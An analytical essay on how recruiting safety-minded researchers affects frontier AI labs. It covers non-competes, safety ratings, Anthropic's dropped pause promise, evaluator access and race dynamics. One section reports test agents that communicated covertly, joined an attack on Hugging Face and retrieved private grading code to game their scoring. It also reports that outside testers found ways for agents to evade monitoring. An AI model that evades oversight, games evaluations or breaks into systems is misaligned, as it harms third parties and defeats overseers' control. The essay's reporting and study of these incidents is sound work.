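Researchers also take methods with them. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method makes models more likely to refuse harmful requests, but it also helped turn a text predictor into a product that millions of people wanted. Schulman moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and to Thinking Machines six months later. His knowledge could make models at either lab both safer and more capable.

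Kaplan's work on scaling had more to do with capabilities. Fletcher and Khan point out that he did it at OpenAI and that it then became the basis of Anthropic's strategy, so both labs used the same analysis to build stronger models. OpenAI published the main results in 2020, so any competitor could have read them. But a paper leaves out much practical knowledge, such as which experiments failed. Li and colleagues cite earlier research showing that engineers carry such knowledge from one employer to the next.

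Safety methods can spread in the same way, but only to labs that people join. If eight engineers leave OpenAI for Anthropic for each one who moves the other way, OpenAI gains few people who have worked with Anthropic's safeguards. It has to learn about those safeguards from publications or from outside evaluators who have seen both companies.

### Non-compete terms

A non-compete clause stops an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. British courts will enforce one if it is no wider than necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets. California has refused to enforce nearly all of them since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 its law has also applied to clauses signed elsewhere. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore move to a rival lab immediately, while one in London may have to wait.

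Google DeepMind has reportedly used noncompete clauses of six to twelve months for some of its AI researchers. According to Nolan, they receive their normal salaries during this time but have no work to do. Even with pay, a year is a long time to be away from a field that changes so quickly. A researcher with a twelve-month clause who quit because they objected to a release couldn't help a more careful rival for a year.

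These clauses offer another explanation for DeepMind's two-year retention rate of 78 per cent, since some researchers may have stayed because they couldn't go where they wanted. The clauses are also evidence that departures are costly, because a company wouldn't pay people not to work for a year unless it thought they could cost it at least as much by working for a competitor.

Non-competes help safety by slowing the spread of capabilities methods. They may also steer researchers towards universities, non-profits and government institutes, which are not rivals and have too few safety researchers. But they make it harder for researchers to punish a careless lab by joining a better one. Exempting people who leave to work on safety could keep most of the benefit and remove most of the harm, though a lab would struggle to check what they did in their new job.

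Californian employers can still protect their secrets in court. Apple, which has lost more than 400 employees to OpenAI, is suing the company. Apple alleges, according to Axios, that OpenAI used internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates. A lawsuit like this may make people who change jobs, and their new employers, more careful about what they bring with them, though it doesn't stop anyone from moving.

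### Automation and the threat to leave

All of this assumes that labs need their researchers, and they may soon need fewer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A researcher's threat to leave has less influence on a lab that can replace much of the lost work with computing power.

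In the earlier example, the lab spent two more months on testing only because a walkout would have hurt it more than the delay. If AI agents could do enough of the researchers' work that a walkout would hurt less than the delay, the lab would be better off releasing the model and letting the researchers leave. They would be just as worried and united, but their threat to leave would no longer be enough to make the lab wait.

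So far the job market shows little sign of this. SignalFire (2026) found that engineers made up 55 per cent of hiring at 12 large technology companies, up from 46 per cent in 2019. Hiring of engineers fell by 11 per cent over that period, compared with 25 per cent for all staff. About 9 per cent of engineers left their jobs in a year, the lowest rate of any corporate function. But low turnover doesn't prove that engineers have a strong bargaining position, because people also stay when they have fewer places to go. These figures mostly describe ordinary software engineers, not the few hundred people who know how to train a frontier model.

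Automation could increase the power of some senior researchers for a while. SignalFire describes experienced engineers who use AI to do work that once took five or six specialists. If one person directs a large part of a lab's research, losing that person disrupts the lab more than losing one member of a big team. Junior researchers would be in a much weaker position, and entry-level hiring at the 12 companies has fallen by about 65 per cent since 2019.

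Axios reports that some researchers believe their expertise will command a premium for only a limited time, and worry that AI will take over more of the work of building new models. This might persuade them to use their influence over safety while they still have it, but it could equally lead them to join whichever lab offers the most valuable shares, since they may not get another chance.

Safety researchers have one reason to expect their value to last. Anthropic warns in its filing that misaligned behaviour by its models could undermine the research those models do for the company, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. While these risks remain, a lab needs people it trusts to check the models' work. Those people could keep their leverage if training runs required their approval, but could lose most of it if managers treated the checks as optional.

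## Whether labs that recruit on safety behave more safely

Two detailed ratings can help compare labs, both for researchers who want to leave a careless lab for a careful one and for anyone asking whether recruiting on safety works. One scores companies' written promises, and the other grades a wider range of evidence, including test results and incidents.

### How the ratings work

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50 per cent for decent detail with important gaps, and 100 per cent for an exemplary treatment. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").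 The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them).

All the scores were low. The median company scored 18 per cent, and a company that matched the best performer on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven independent experts graded the companies in the domains they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain scores, using the US scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

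The table shows how the five main frontier labs did.

| Lab | Framework score, 2025 | Framework governance, 2025 | Index overall, 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | D+ |
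| xAI | 16% | 16% | F (0.65) | D- | F | F |

### Who ranks higher

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three labs that offer recruits a safety mission, rank first, second and third in the index. With only five labs, these three would take the top three places, in any order, by chance one time in ten. The framework scores fit the pattern less well, because Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta described possible disasters more concretely, while Google DeepMind's framework relied on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

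Anthropic, which stresses safety most when it hires, comes first in both ratings, but its lead over OpenAI depends heavily on its scores for governance and disclosure. In the framework scores, Anthropic is far ahead on governance, but averaging only the other three areas would put OpenAI first, with 33 per cent to Anthropic's 29.

Similarly, almost 60 per cent of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the index comes from how the company is organised and what it tells the public. Converted into points, Anthropic's six domain grades add up to 2.7 more than OpenAI's, with governance accounting for 1.0 of this and information sharing for 0.6. Both domains matter, but they are only indirect evidence of whether a lab tests a model properly and holds it back if the results are bad.

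Risk assessment is the domain closest to that question because it covers the tests labs actually ran on their main models. All three labs got a C+, but the experts put OpenAI slightly ahead because it tested for a wider range of dangers and worked with more outside testers. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic had the best score in every domain.

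Anthropic did better on current harms, a category that covers safety test results, incidents, privacy and military use. The experts praised its test results and its refusal to allow domestic surveillance, but criticised its military work. OpenAI and Google faced lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to suicides. Such lawsuits partly reflect who uses a product, because a chatbot with a huge audience reaches more vulnerable people than a tool for programmers does.

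None of the labs scored well on preparing for AI that could escape human control. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other labs failed. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

### What written promises are worth

Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75 per cent for its "speak-up culture" because it promised in its framework to protect whistleblowers. OpenAI got only 25 per cent because it mentioned a whistleblower policy in its framework but didn't rule out retaliation. The Future of Life Institute's experts, who looked beyond the frameworks, rated OpenAI higher, giving it a C for governance and accountability and xAI an F. OpenAI was one of only two companies that had published a whistleblower policy. Neither rating involved a survey of the labs' employees, which would be the obvious way to find out whether they feel free to speak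 up.

xAI's record gives more reason to doubt its written promises. Its framework committed the company to sharing test results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cybersecurity, and the final version, published the following month, left those limits out.

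G42, an Emirati technology firm, came third in the framework scores. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. They also point out that companies outside the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises, because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

The error can also go the other way, because a lab may do more than it promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a lab's practice is better or worse than its written promises. A better test is what labs do when keeping a promise requires a sacrifice.

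### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. If the safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next level, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) repeated the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

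Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to follow them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

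The two lists differ most for very capable models. Suppose a model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise governments on detecting such threats. For the industry, it recommends a strong argument that even well-funded attackers won't become significantly more dangerous by using or stealing the model. Under its policy, Anthropic could carry on if it took its own planned steps but couldn't make that argument.

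Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argued that if a careful lab stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

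*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, adds that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But the post concedes that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Many now expected it to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. He asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't. One of the index's experts likewise thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

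The critics have the stronger argument about the original promise. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because a lab is most tempted to continue then, and Anthropic could have foreseen competition in 2023. Its defenders can fairly reply that a modest promise it keeps is better than a bold one it expects to break. Anthropic also explained the change at length, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework without clear justification.

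Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has a right to be consulted. Staff who joined because of the promise could therefore argue for keeping it but had no vote.

According to METR, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also written conditions for halting development into their frameworks. OpenAI later allowed itself to take competitors' releases into account, loosening its requirements ten months before Anthropic did. The index's experts judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier commitments to pause, and that Meta had weakened its own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all recruit on safety, therefore loosened their commitments, as did Meta, which doesn't. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to weaken before governments had built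 a durable replacement.

### Conduct after the retreat

Anthropic's new policy relies partly on public goals with target dates, which the company grades itself on but doesn't treat as firm commitments. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system for finding weaknesses in its protections against chemical and biological misuse. The system had to do at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. This is modest evidence because Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, but it has some weight because a missed date would have been public.

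A better test came on 30 November, when Anthropic postponed its next frontier model by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said he might extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic held back a particular model for a stated time, while OpenAI had been selling GPT-6 Astra since September. This is close to evidence that a lab gave something up for safety.

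How much Anthropic gave up by delaying the release is less clear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much damage. They may have taken the delay as a sign that the new model was powerful, and Anthropic could keep selling its existing models in the meantime.

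Nolan also reports that Anthropic was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. This suggests one way recruiting on safety could restrain a lab even if its staff have no formal power. Many of the people Anthropic wants to hire belong to that community or respect its opinion, so losing its approval would make recruiting harder. A lab that never recruited from that community could ignore the criticism more easily. But nobody has shown that this was why Anthropic delayed the model, and it had other reasons to do so, since its models had recently broken into other people's computers.

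### Models that broke into real systems

The Future of Life Institute published the index in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. The two companies that did best in it, OpenAI and Anthropic, both had test models that broke into real computer systems that summer, so a high rating evidently didn't mean that a lab had its models under control.

METR's August investigation of OpenAI's incident found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI would score their test. OpenAI also said that five agents had run commands on its own research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code.

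Shortly before, the index's experts had identified a related weakness at OpenAI. The company had disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after many of its own staff had already been using a model, so the experts recommended assessing the risks before broad internal use. They noted that OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to internal use. Other companies may have had the same weakness without disclosing it.

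OpenAI soon paused some of its research and training, whereas Anthropic saw no need for a pause in August and took steps towards one only later. OpenAI reacted more strongly at first, even though Anthropic emphasises safety more in its recruiting. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was more careful, because hundreds of its agents had attacked another firm, which gave it more to fix than Anthropic had.

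OpenAI also let outsiders examine the remedy. Two researchers, from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents in July. In October METR reported that the researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs, as well as evaluations, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

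Anthropic's delay in November was also aimed at hacking, so it may have been part of a slower response to the same kind of danger. Both companies disclosed the incidents and then changed how they worked. The incidents give little reason to think that the lab with more mission-motivated staff was better at preventing a break-out or quicker to act on one.

### Access for outside evaluators

In June 2026 one of the index's experts described Anthropic as having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", while OpenAI did well on outside testing. Anthropic, the lab that recruits hardest on safety, was therefore behind on one of the most useful checks. Stelling and colleagues had also found that none of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and all of them scored zero on that criterion.

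Both labs have since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, comparing them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has assessors inside OpenAI who work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication delays.

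Anthropic has given one evaluator, METR, broad access, while OpenAI has given four evaluators defined tasks. Suppose an evaluator is checking how a lab monitors its agents and finds signs that managers ignored a warning about training. METR's staff at Anthropic could probably follow this up, whereas an assessor at OpenAI might first need the company to widen the agreed scope. But four organisations are more likely to notice something that one would miss, and a lab would find it harder to put pressure on all four.

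Publication delays could matter more than redactions. A report that a model is unsafe is much less useful if it appears a month after the release. OpenAI can only ask for a delay, but an evaluator that wants to keep its access may find it hard to refuse. The same worry applies to METR at Anthropic, since an evaluator working inside a company depends partly on the company's goodwill.

To OpenAI's credit, it signed an agreement with METR in November, a month after METR published the embarrassing results about OpenAI's monitoring. It had also let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack before Amodei promised evaluators permanent access to Anthropic. The two labs may be pushing each other to do better, as Anthropic's talk of a "race to the top" implies. But OpenAI had just had a very public accident and needed someone credible to vouch for it, which may explain its openness more than either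 company's staff does.

### Other explanations for the ranking

The ratings reward some of the things a lab does to recruit. The index gives a company credit when its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, when it publishes safety research and when it completes the institute's survey. A lab that wants to attract worried researchers has reason to do all three, even if it never delays a model. Two equally careful labs could therefore get different grades because one is more public about its concerns.

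Some of the bias works against Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside. If mission-motivated staff help mainly by noticing problems early and fixing them quietly, the index won't capture much of their contribution.

Anthropic's corporate structure explains part of its lead. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75 per cent for having a Responsible Scaling Officer and 75 per cent for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, while most companies got nothing for either. The index's governance grade also depends partly on whether a company's legal form puts safety ahead of profit. Most current staff joined after the founders had set up these structures, so recruiting them can't have caused this part of the lead.

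The founders' views are the most serious alternative explanation, since people who left OpenAI over safety would probably have written a safety framework whomever they hired. But a founder's concern about safety isn't enough, because Elon Musk has warned about AI for years and supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, yet the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They also saw a gap between what Demis Hassabis says about safety and how Google behaves towards regulators, though Hassabis runs only one part of Google, so his beliefs may matter less there than Amodei's do at Anthropic.

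Customers also affect how safely a lab behaves. A bank that buys an AI model wants it to be predictable and secure, so a lab that sells mainly to businesses can make money from some kinds of caution. But businesses mostly pay to protect themselves from harm. They have little reason to pay for research on keeping future models under human control, so customer demand doesn't easily explain why a lab would do that research.

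Regulation explains what the labs have in common better than how they differ. California's law and the European Union's AI Act apply to all five labs, and the Future of Life Institute notes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. California's law can also make promises vaguer, because a lab can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will". The maximum fine is small, at about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

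Meta's progress shows how hard it is to separate these causes. It rose from sixth place to fourth in the index between December 2025 and July 2026, though its grade only went from D to D+ and the companies just above it got worse. The experts noticed a change in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle. But Meta had also hired many researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025, and they may have brought more careful habits with them. New laws were also coming into force, and any of these changes could explain such a small improvement.

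### Separating staff from leaders

The most useful comparison would be a lab whose staff changed while its leaders stayed the same. OpenAI came close in 2024, when about half of its AGI safety researchers left and Altman remained in charge. In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its framework and released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. We would expect this if the researchers who left had been restraining the company. But Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also weakened their commitments, so growing competition explains the looser framework at least as well.

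Comparing OpenAI with another lab over the same period could remove some of the effect of competition. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI gave outside testers eight weeks before each major release in 2023 and three weeks in 2025, while Google DeepMind kept its safety staff and went from eight weeks to six. If competition affected both labs equally, it would explain two weeks of OpenAI's five-week reduction, and the departures of its safety staff might explain the other three. The estimate would be wrong if something else had changed only at OpenAI, such as the sudden popularity of ChatGPT.

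Neither rating can provide these figures, because Stelling and colleagues scored documents from a single period, and the Future of Life Institute began its index only in December 2024, after about half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers had left. Testing times are also a better measure, because a lab can't improve them by rewriting a policy.

Anthropic may now be another test. Its founders are still in charge, but much of its staff is new and had good financial reasons to join. If the founders' views determine the company's conduct, this change should make little difference. If mission-motivated staff matter, the company should become less careful as their share of the workforce shrinks. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it also let METR in and postponed a model.

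The opposite comparison, a new leader with the same staff, is even rarer. OpenAI replaced Altman as CEO in November 2023, but he was back within five days, before anyone could have changed how the company tested its models.

METR could collect better evidence than any of this because it now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Those people could record each time safety staff asked for a delay or restriction, how serious the danger was, and what managers decided. If similar requests succeeded more often at Anthropic, that would suggest its managers listen more, though the founders might be the reason. If requests succeeded equally often at both labs but Anthropic's staff made more of them, recruiting would be the more likely explanation for the difference between the labs.

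## Whether safety-minded staff also speed up the race

Safety-minded staff can make their own lab more careful and still leave the world less safe. They add to the talent available for capabilities research, the work that makes models more powerful. They make their employer more credible to recruits, customers and governments. They may also help a careful lab catch up with its rivals, which then face another strong competitor. Suppose, using invented figures, that these staff cut their own lab's chance of causing a catastrophe from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, but the extra competition raises the chance at each of three rivals from 4 per cent to 5. The chance that at least one of the four labs causes a catastrophe then rises from about 15 per cent to 16.

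### The case for joining

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised 2024), a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues for joining such a company, though with many reservations. Safety researchers inside a lab can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders, and they work alongside the people whose systems they want to make safer. 80,000 Hours thinks people in safety research, risk policy and information security can reduce risk even if their company increases it overall.

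A responsible company could also do things that outsiders can't, such as testing the most advanced systems for danger and warning others credibly, using its own models for safety research, and setting an example for the industry. Most of this requires being at or near the frontier, so anyone who trusts the company enough has a reason to help it succeed.

80,000 Hours says employees can act as part of a company's "conscience" by complaining or resigning, but it expects that this will often make no difference and says it shouldn't be a big reason to take a job. That fits what happened to OpenAI's safety teams, whose members could give advice but seldom made the decisions.

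People can also use what they learned at a lab after they leave, sometimes in jobs that involve checking the labs. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

In its guide, 80,000 Hours warns that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier labs, including those in sales and communications, probably speed up progress towards dangerous systems. As a rule of thumb, it advises against work whose main effect is to speed up that progress, though it allows exceptions. It gives this advice even though a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

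### The case against

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at the training programme AI Safety Camp, thinks even the safety jobs do harm. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen (2024) argues that labs add new abilities to their models faster than safety researchers can learn to contain them. Ellen also argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help engineers build better products, and that research on a dangerous ability may give colleagues the idea of developing it. Managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to commercial work, although Ellen's example, at Google DeepMind, was a rumour Ellen couldn't confirm.

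Ellen also argues that visible safety work helps a lab recruit idealistic capabilities researchers. The field experiments on hiring make this plausible. Four sentences about a social mission raised applications for data-entry work by about a quarter, and a team of respected safety researchers is probably more persuasive. If Ellen is right, the safety researchers who make a lab's promise believable also help it hire people who will build stronger models.

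80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that for some people even a non-safety job at a lab could be the best next step. Another reader argued that turning down a safety job changes little, because somebody less skilled and less worried will take it and the lab can still point to its safety team. This reader would even accept capabilities jobs, arguing that colleagues dismiss a safety specialist's warnings more easily than an engineer's.

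Ellen answered that this treats a collective decision as an individual one. A single refusal may achieve nothing, but if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the labs, a whole community would see that it should oppose their work. Ellen would rather the labs employed "less talented sketchy-looking people". That would make the labs slower and less trusted, but also less careful, so it would help only if their speed and reputation were more dangerous than their carelessness. The argument is also weaker now because the labs recruit so widely that a boycott by people worried about safety would remove a smaller share of their talent than in 2021, though it could still damage a lab's reputation.

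### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best historical test of Ellen's claim about products. People choose the better of two answers or actions, and one model learns to predict their choices. The main model then learns to produce what that model rates highly. The method lets people teach a goal they can recognise but can't write as a formula.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and others, describes a method for training software agents using human judgements. According to its abstract, which Ellen quotes in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025), the agents learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots while people judged less than 1 per cent of the agents' actions. The abstract says this reduces the work of human oversight enough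 to make it practical, which appeals to both safety researchers and product managers.

The safety project also created a reason to build bigger language models. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model capable of "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". According to Hao's book on OpenAI, which Ellen quotes, he and other safety researchers therefore trained larger and larger models with Alec Radford, who had developed the first GPT. The result was GPT-2, one of the largest models in the industry at the time.

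Training models on human feedback later proved very valuable commercially. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method.

80,000 Hours accepts that the method arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall. Ellen considers the safety gains superficial and thinks customers and regulators would have forced any company to make similar improvements. But if customers would have demanded the method anyway, its commercial benefits would also have arrived without the safety researchers. In that case, their work made both the safety gains and the faster progress happen earlier. Whether that was harmful depends on how many years earlier, which nobody has measured well.

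### Three hires

Judging a recruit's effect means comparing the risk if that person takes the job with the risk if the lab hires the next candidate. The table makes this comparison for three people, using invented units. A minus sign means that risk falls.

| Hire | Risk removed | Risk added | Hire's net effect | Replacement's net effect | Difference the hire makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher, hard to replace | 100 | 30 | −70 | −20 | −50 |
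| Capabilities researcher, easy to replace | 10 | 100 | +90 | +95 | −5 |
| Capabilities researcher, hard to replace | 10 | 100 | +90 | +40 | +50 |

Two capabilities researchers can do the same work and care equally about safety, yet affect risk in opposite ways if one is much harder to replace. Hiring the one who is easy to replace slightly lowers risk, because the next candidate would have built much the same thing with less care. The other hire raises risk considerably, because the lab would have made much less progress without that person.

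A stronger safety motive wouldn't easily change this. Hiring the hard-to-replace capabilities researcher would make the world safer only if they removed more than 60 units of risk, instead of 10. A safety researcher who did the same work purely for the salary would still lower risk by 50. Motives matter only if they change what people do in the job, such as which projects they choose or whether they report a failed test.

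The safety researcher's effect on risk depends on the kind of research they do. Suppose their methods mainly improve products, so the researcher removes 30 units of risk and adds 100, while a less able replacement would remove 10 and add 40. Hiring the better researcher then adds a net 70 units instead of 30, which leaves risk 40 units higher. Much of the dispute between Ellen and 80,000 Hours is about which of these examples is closer to real safety research.

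The table leaves out what happens to the candidate who didn't get the job. If a rival short of staff hires the person who came second for the easily filled capabilities post, and their work there adds 60 units, the effect of the original hire changes from −5 to +55. Hiring someone who is easy to replace at one lab can therefore still increase capabilities research across the industry. If the labs were short of chips instead of people, the runner-up might end up in ordinary software work, and the small benefit would remain.

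80,000 Hours gives little weight to the excuse that someone else would have done the work. It thinks talent is a substantial bottleneck, citing the labs' high salaries and fast hiring. It also notes that a job offer is some evidence that a person would do the work better than the next candidate, which is a disadvantage if the work is harmful. An anonymous adviser it quotes is less worried, because about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021 and one more researcher made little difference to a field that size. But if 300 people do most of the work that advances frontier models, adding one is a proportional increase 20 times as large.

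The effect of joining a lab also depends on what the recruit would have done otherwise. If the safety researcher in the table would have removed 40 units of risk at an outside evaluator, joining the lab lowers risk by only 10 units more. Carlsmith, who worried about this before joining Anthropic, also argued that a person can do good at a company that does harm overall, so he couldn't decide whether to work at Anthropic just by deciding whether it should exist.

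### The less careful rival

Many people at frontier labs justify building powerful models by arguing that a careful lab has to stay at the frontier because its rivals are worse. They reason that if someone is going to build superintelligence soon anyway, it is better for the most careful developer to get there first, or at least to have enough influence to set standards. Carlsmith goes further and says the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else might do so instead.

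Amodei used similar reasoning at OpenAI. According to Hao, he argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have a lead over others. Some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach, but Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. His plan required control over both training and release, which his group didn't have. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and Amodei reportedly felt that Altman had misled him.

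GPT-3 then encouraged competitors to work on large language models, although it was supposed to keep them behind. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) put more resources into these models. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI's safety group in 2019, had already circulated a memo recommending this. Researchers at Google and Meta asked for similar resources, but the companies' leaders didn't fully commit until ChatGPT appeared.

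Hao concludes that no other company would have spent that much on scaling before ChatGPT, contrary to the assumption that someone else would have done it anyway. Ellen guesses that OpenAI made a product like ChatGPT arrive at least a few years earlier. The essay is openly one-sided, and Ellen admits that Ilya Sutskever, Altman and others outside the safety group also pushed for scale. Still, Amodei closely resembles the third hire in the table, who has safety motives and whose capabilities work would have been hard to replace.

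One defence of this history is that if researchers had held back while chips kept improving, a later developer could have scaled up very suddenly, leaving society less time to adapt. Ellen quotes Christiano as saying that this effect now looks real, and probably larger than the benefit of the extra safety work a delay would have allowed. Ellen replies that training bigger models also increases demand for chips, so manufacturers make more of them. Both effects are plausible, and their relative size depends on how much of the growth in chips would have happened without large AI models.

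### Why every lab can believe it

Staff know their own lab's precautions and good intentions from the inside, but learn about rivals mostly through their accidents and broken promises. They have also usually chosen the lab they trust most. So people at five labs would naturally and sincerely believe that theirs is the most careful, though at least four of the groups would be wrong. Ellen made this point to 80,000 Hours, suggesting that staff at three competing labs were probably all using the same argument.

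Even labs that care only about safety can end up racing. The table shows one lab's hypothetical estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, and its rival makes the same estimates with the roles reversed.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| This lab goes slowly | 5% | 20% |
| This lab goes fast | 10% | 15% |

If the rival goes fast, this lab can lower its estimated risk from 20 to 15 per cent by going fast too. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and accept a 15 per cent risk, although both would prefer to go slowly and face a risk of 5 per cent. With these figures, a lab should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted tools that could make such a coordinated slowdown possible.

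In this example, the wish to prevent a catastrophe is the reason to hurry. A researcher who cares only about pay lacks that reason and might be easier to persuade to wait. Jacob Coxon made much the same criticism of Anthropic's staff, as Fortune (2026) reported when he resigned.

The labs have written versions of the argument into their policies. Anthropic promises to delay a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and if its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless rival has a similarly capable model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but if two equally advanced labs adopted this policy and couldn't prove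 to each other that they were careful, neither would have to pause.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to loosen its requirements after a rival's careless release if it first confirms that the risks have really changed, announces the adjustment, checks that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its own safeguards more protective. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them. If every careful lab had such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their standards, even if each remained a little better than the worst.

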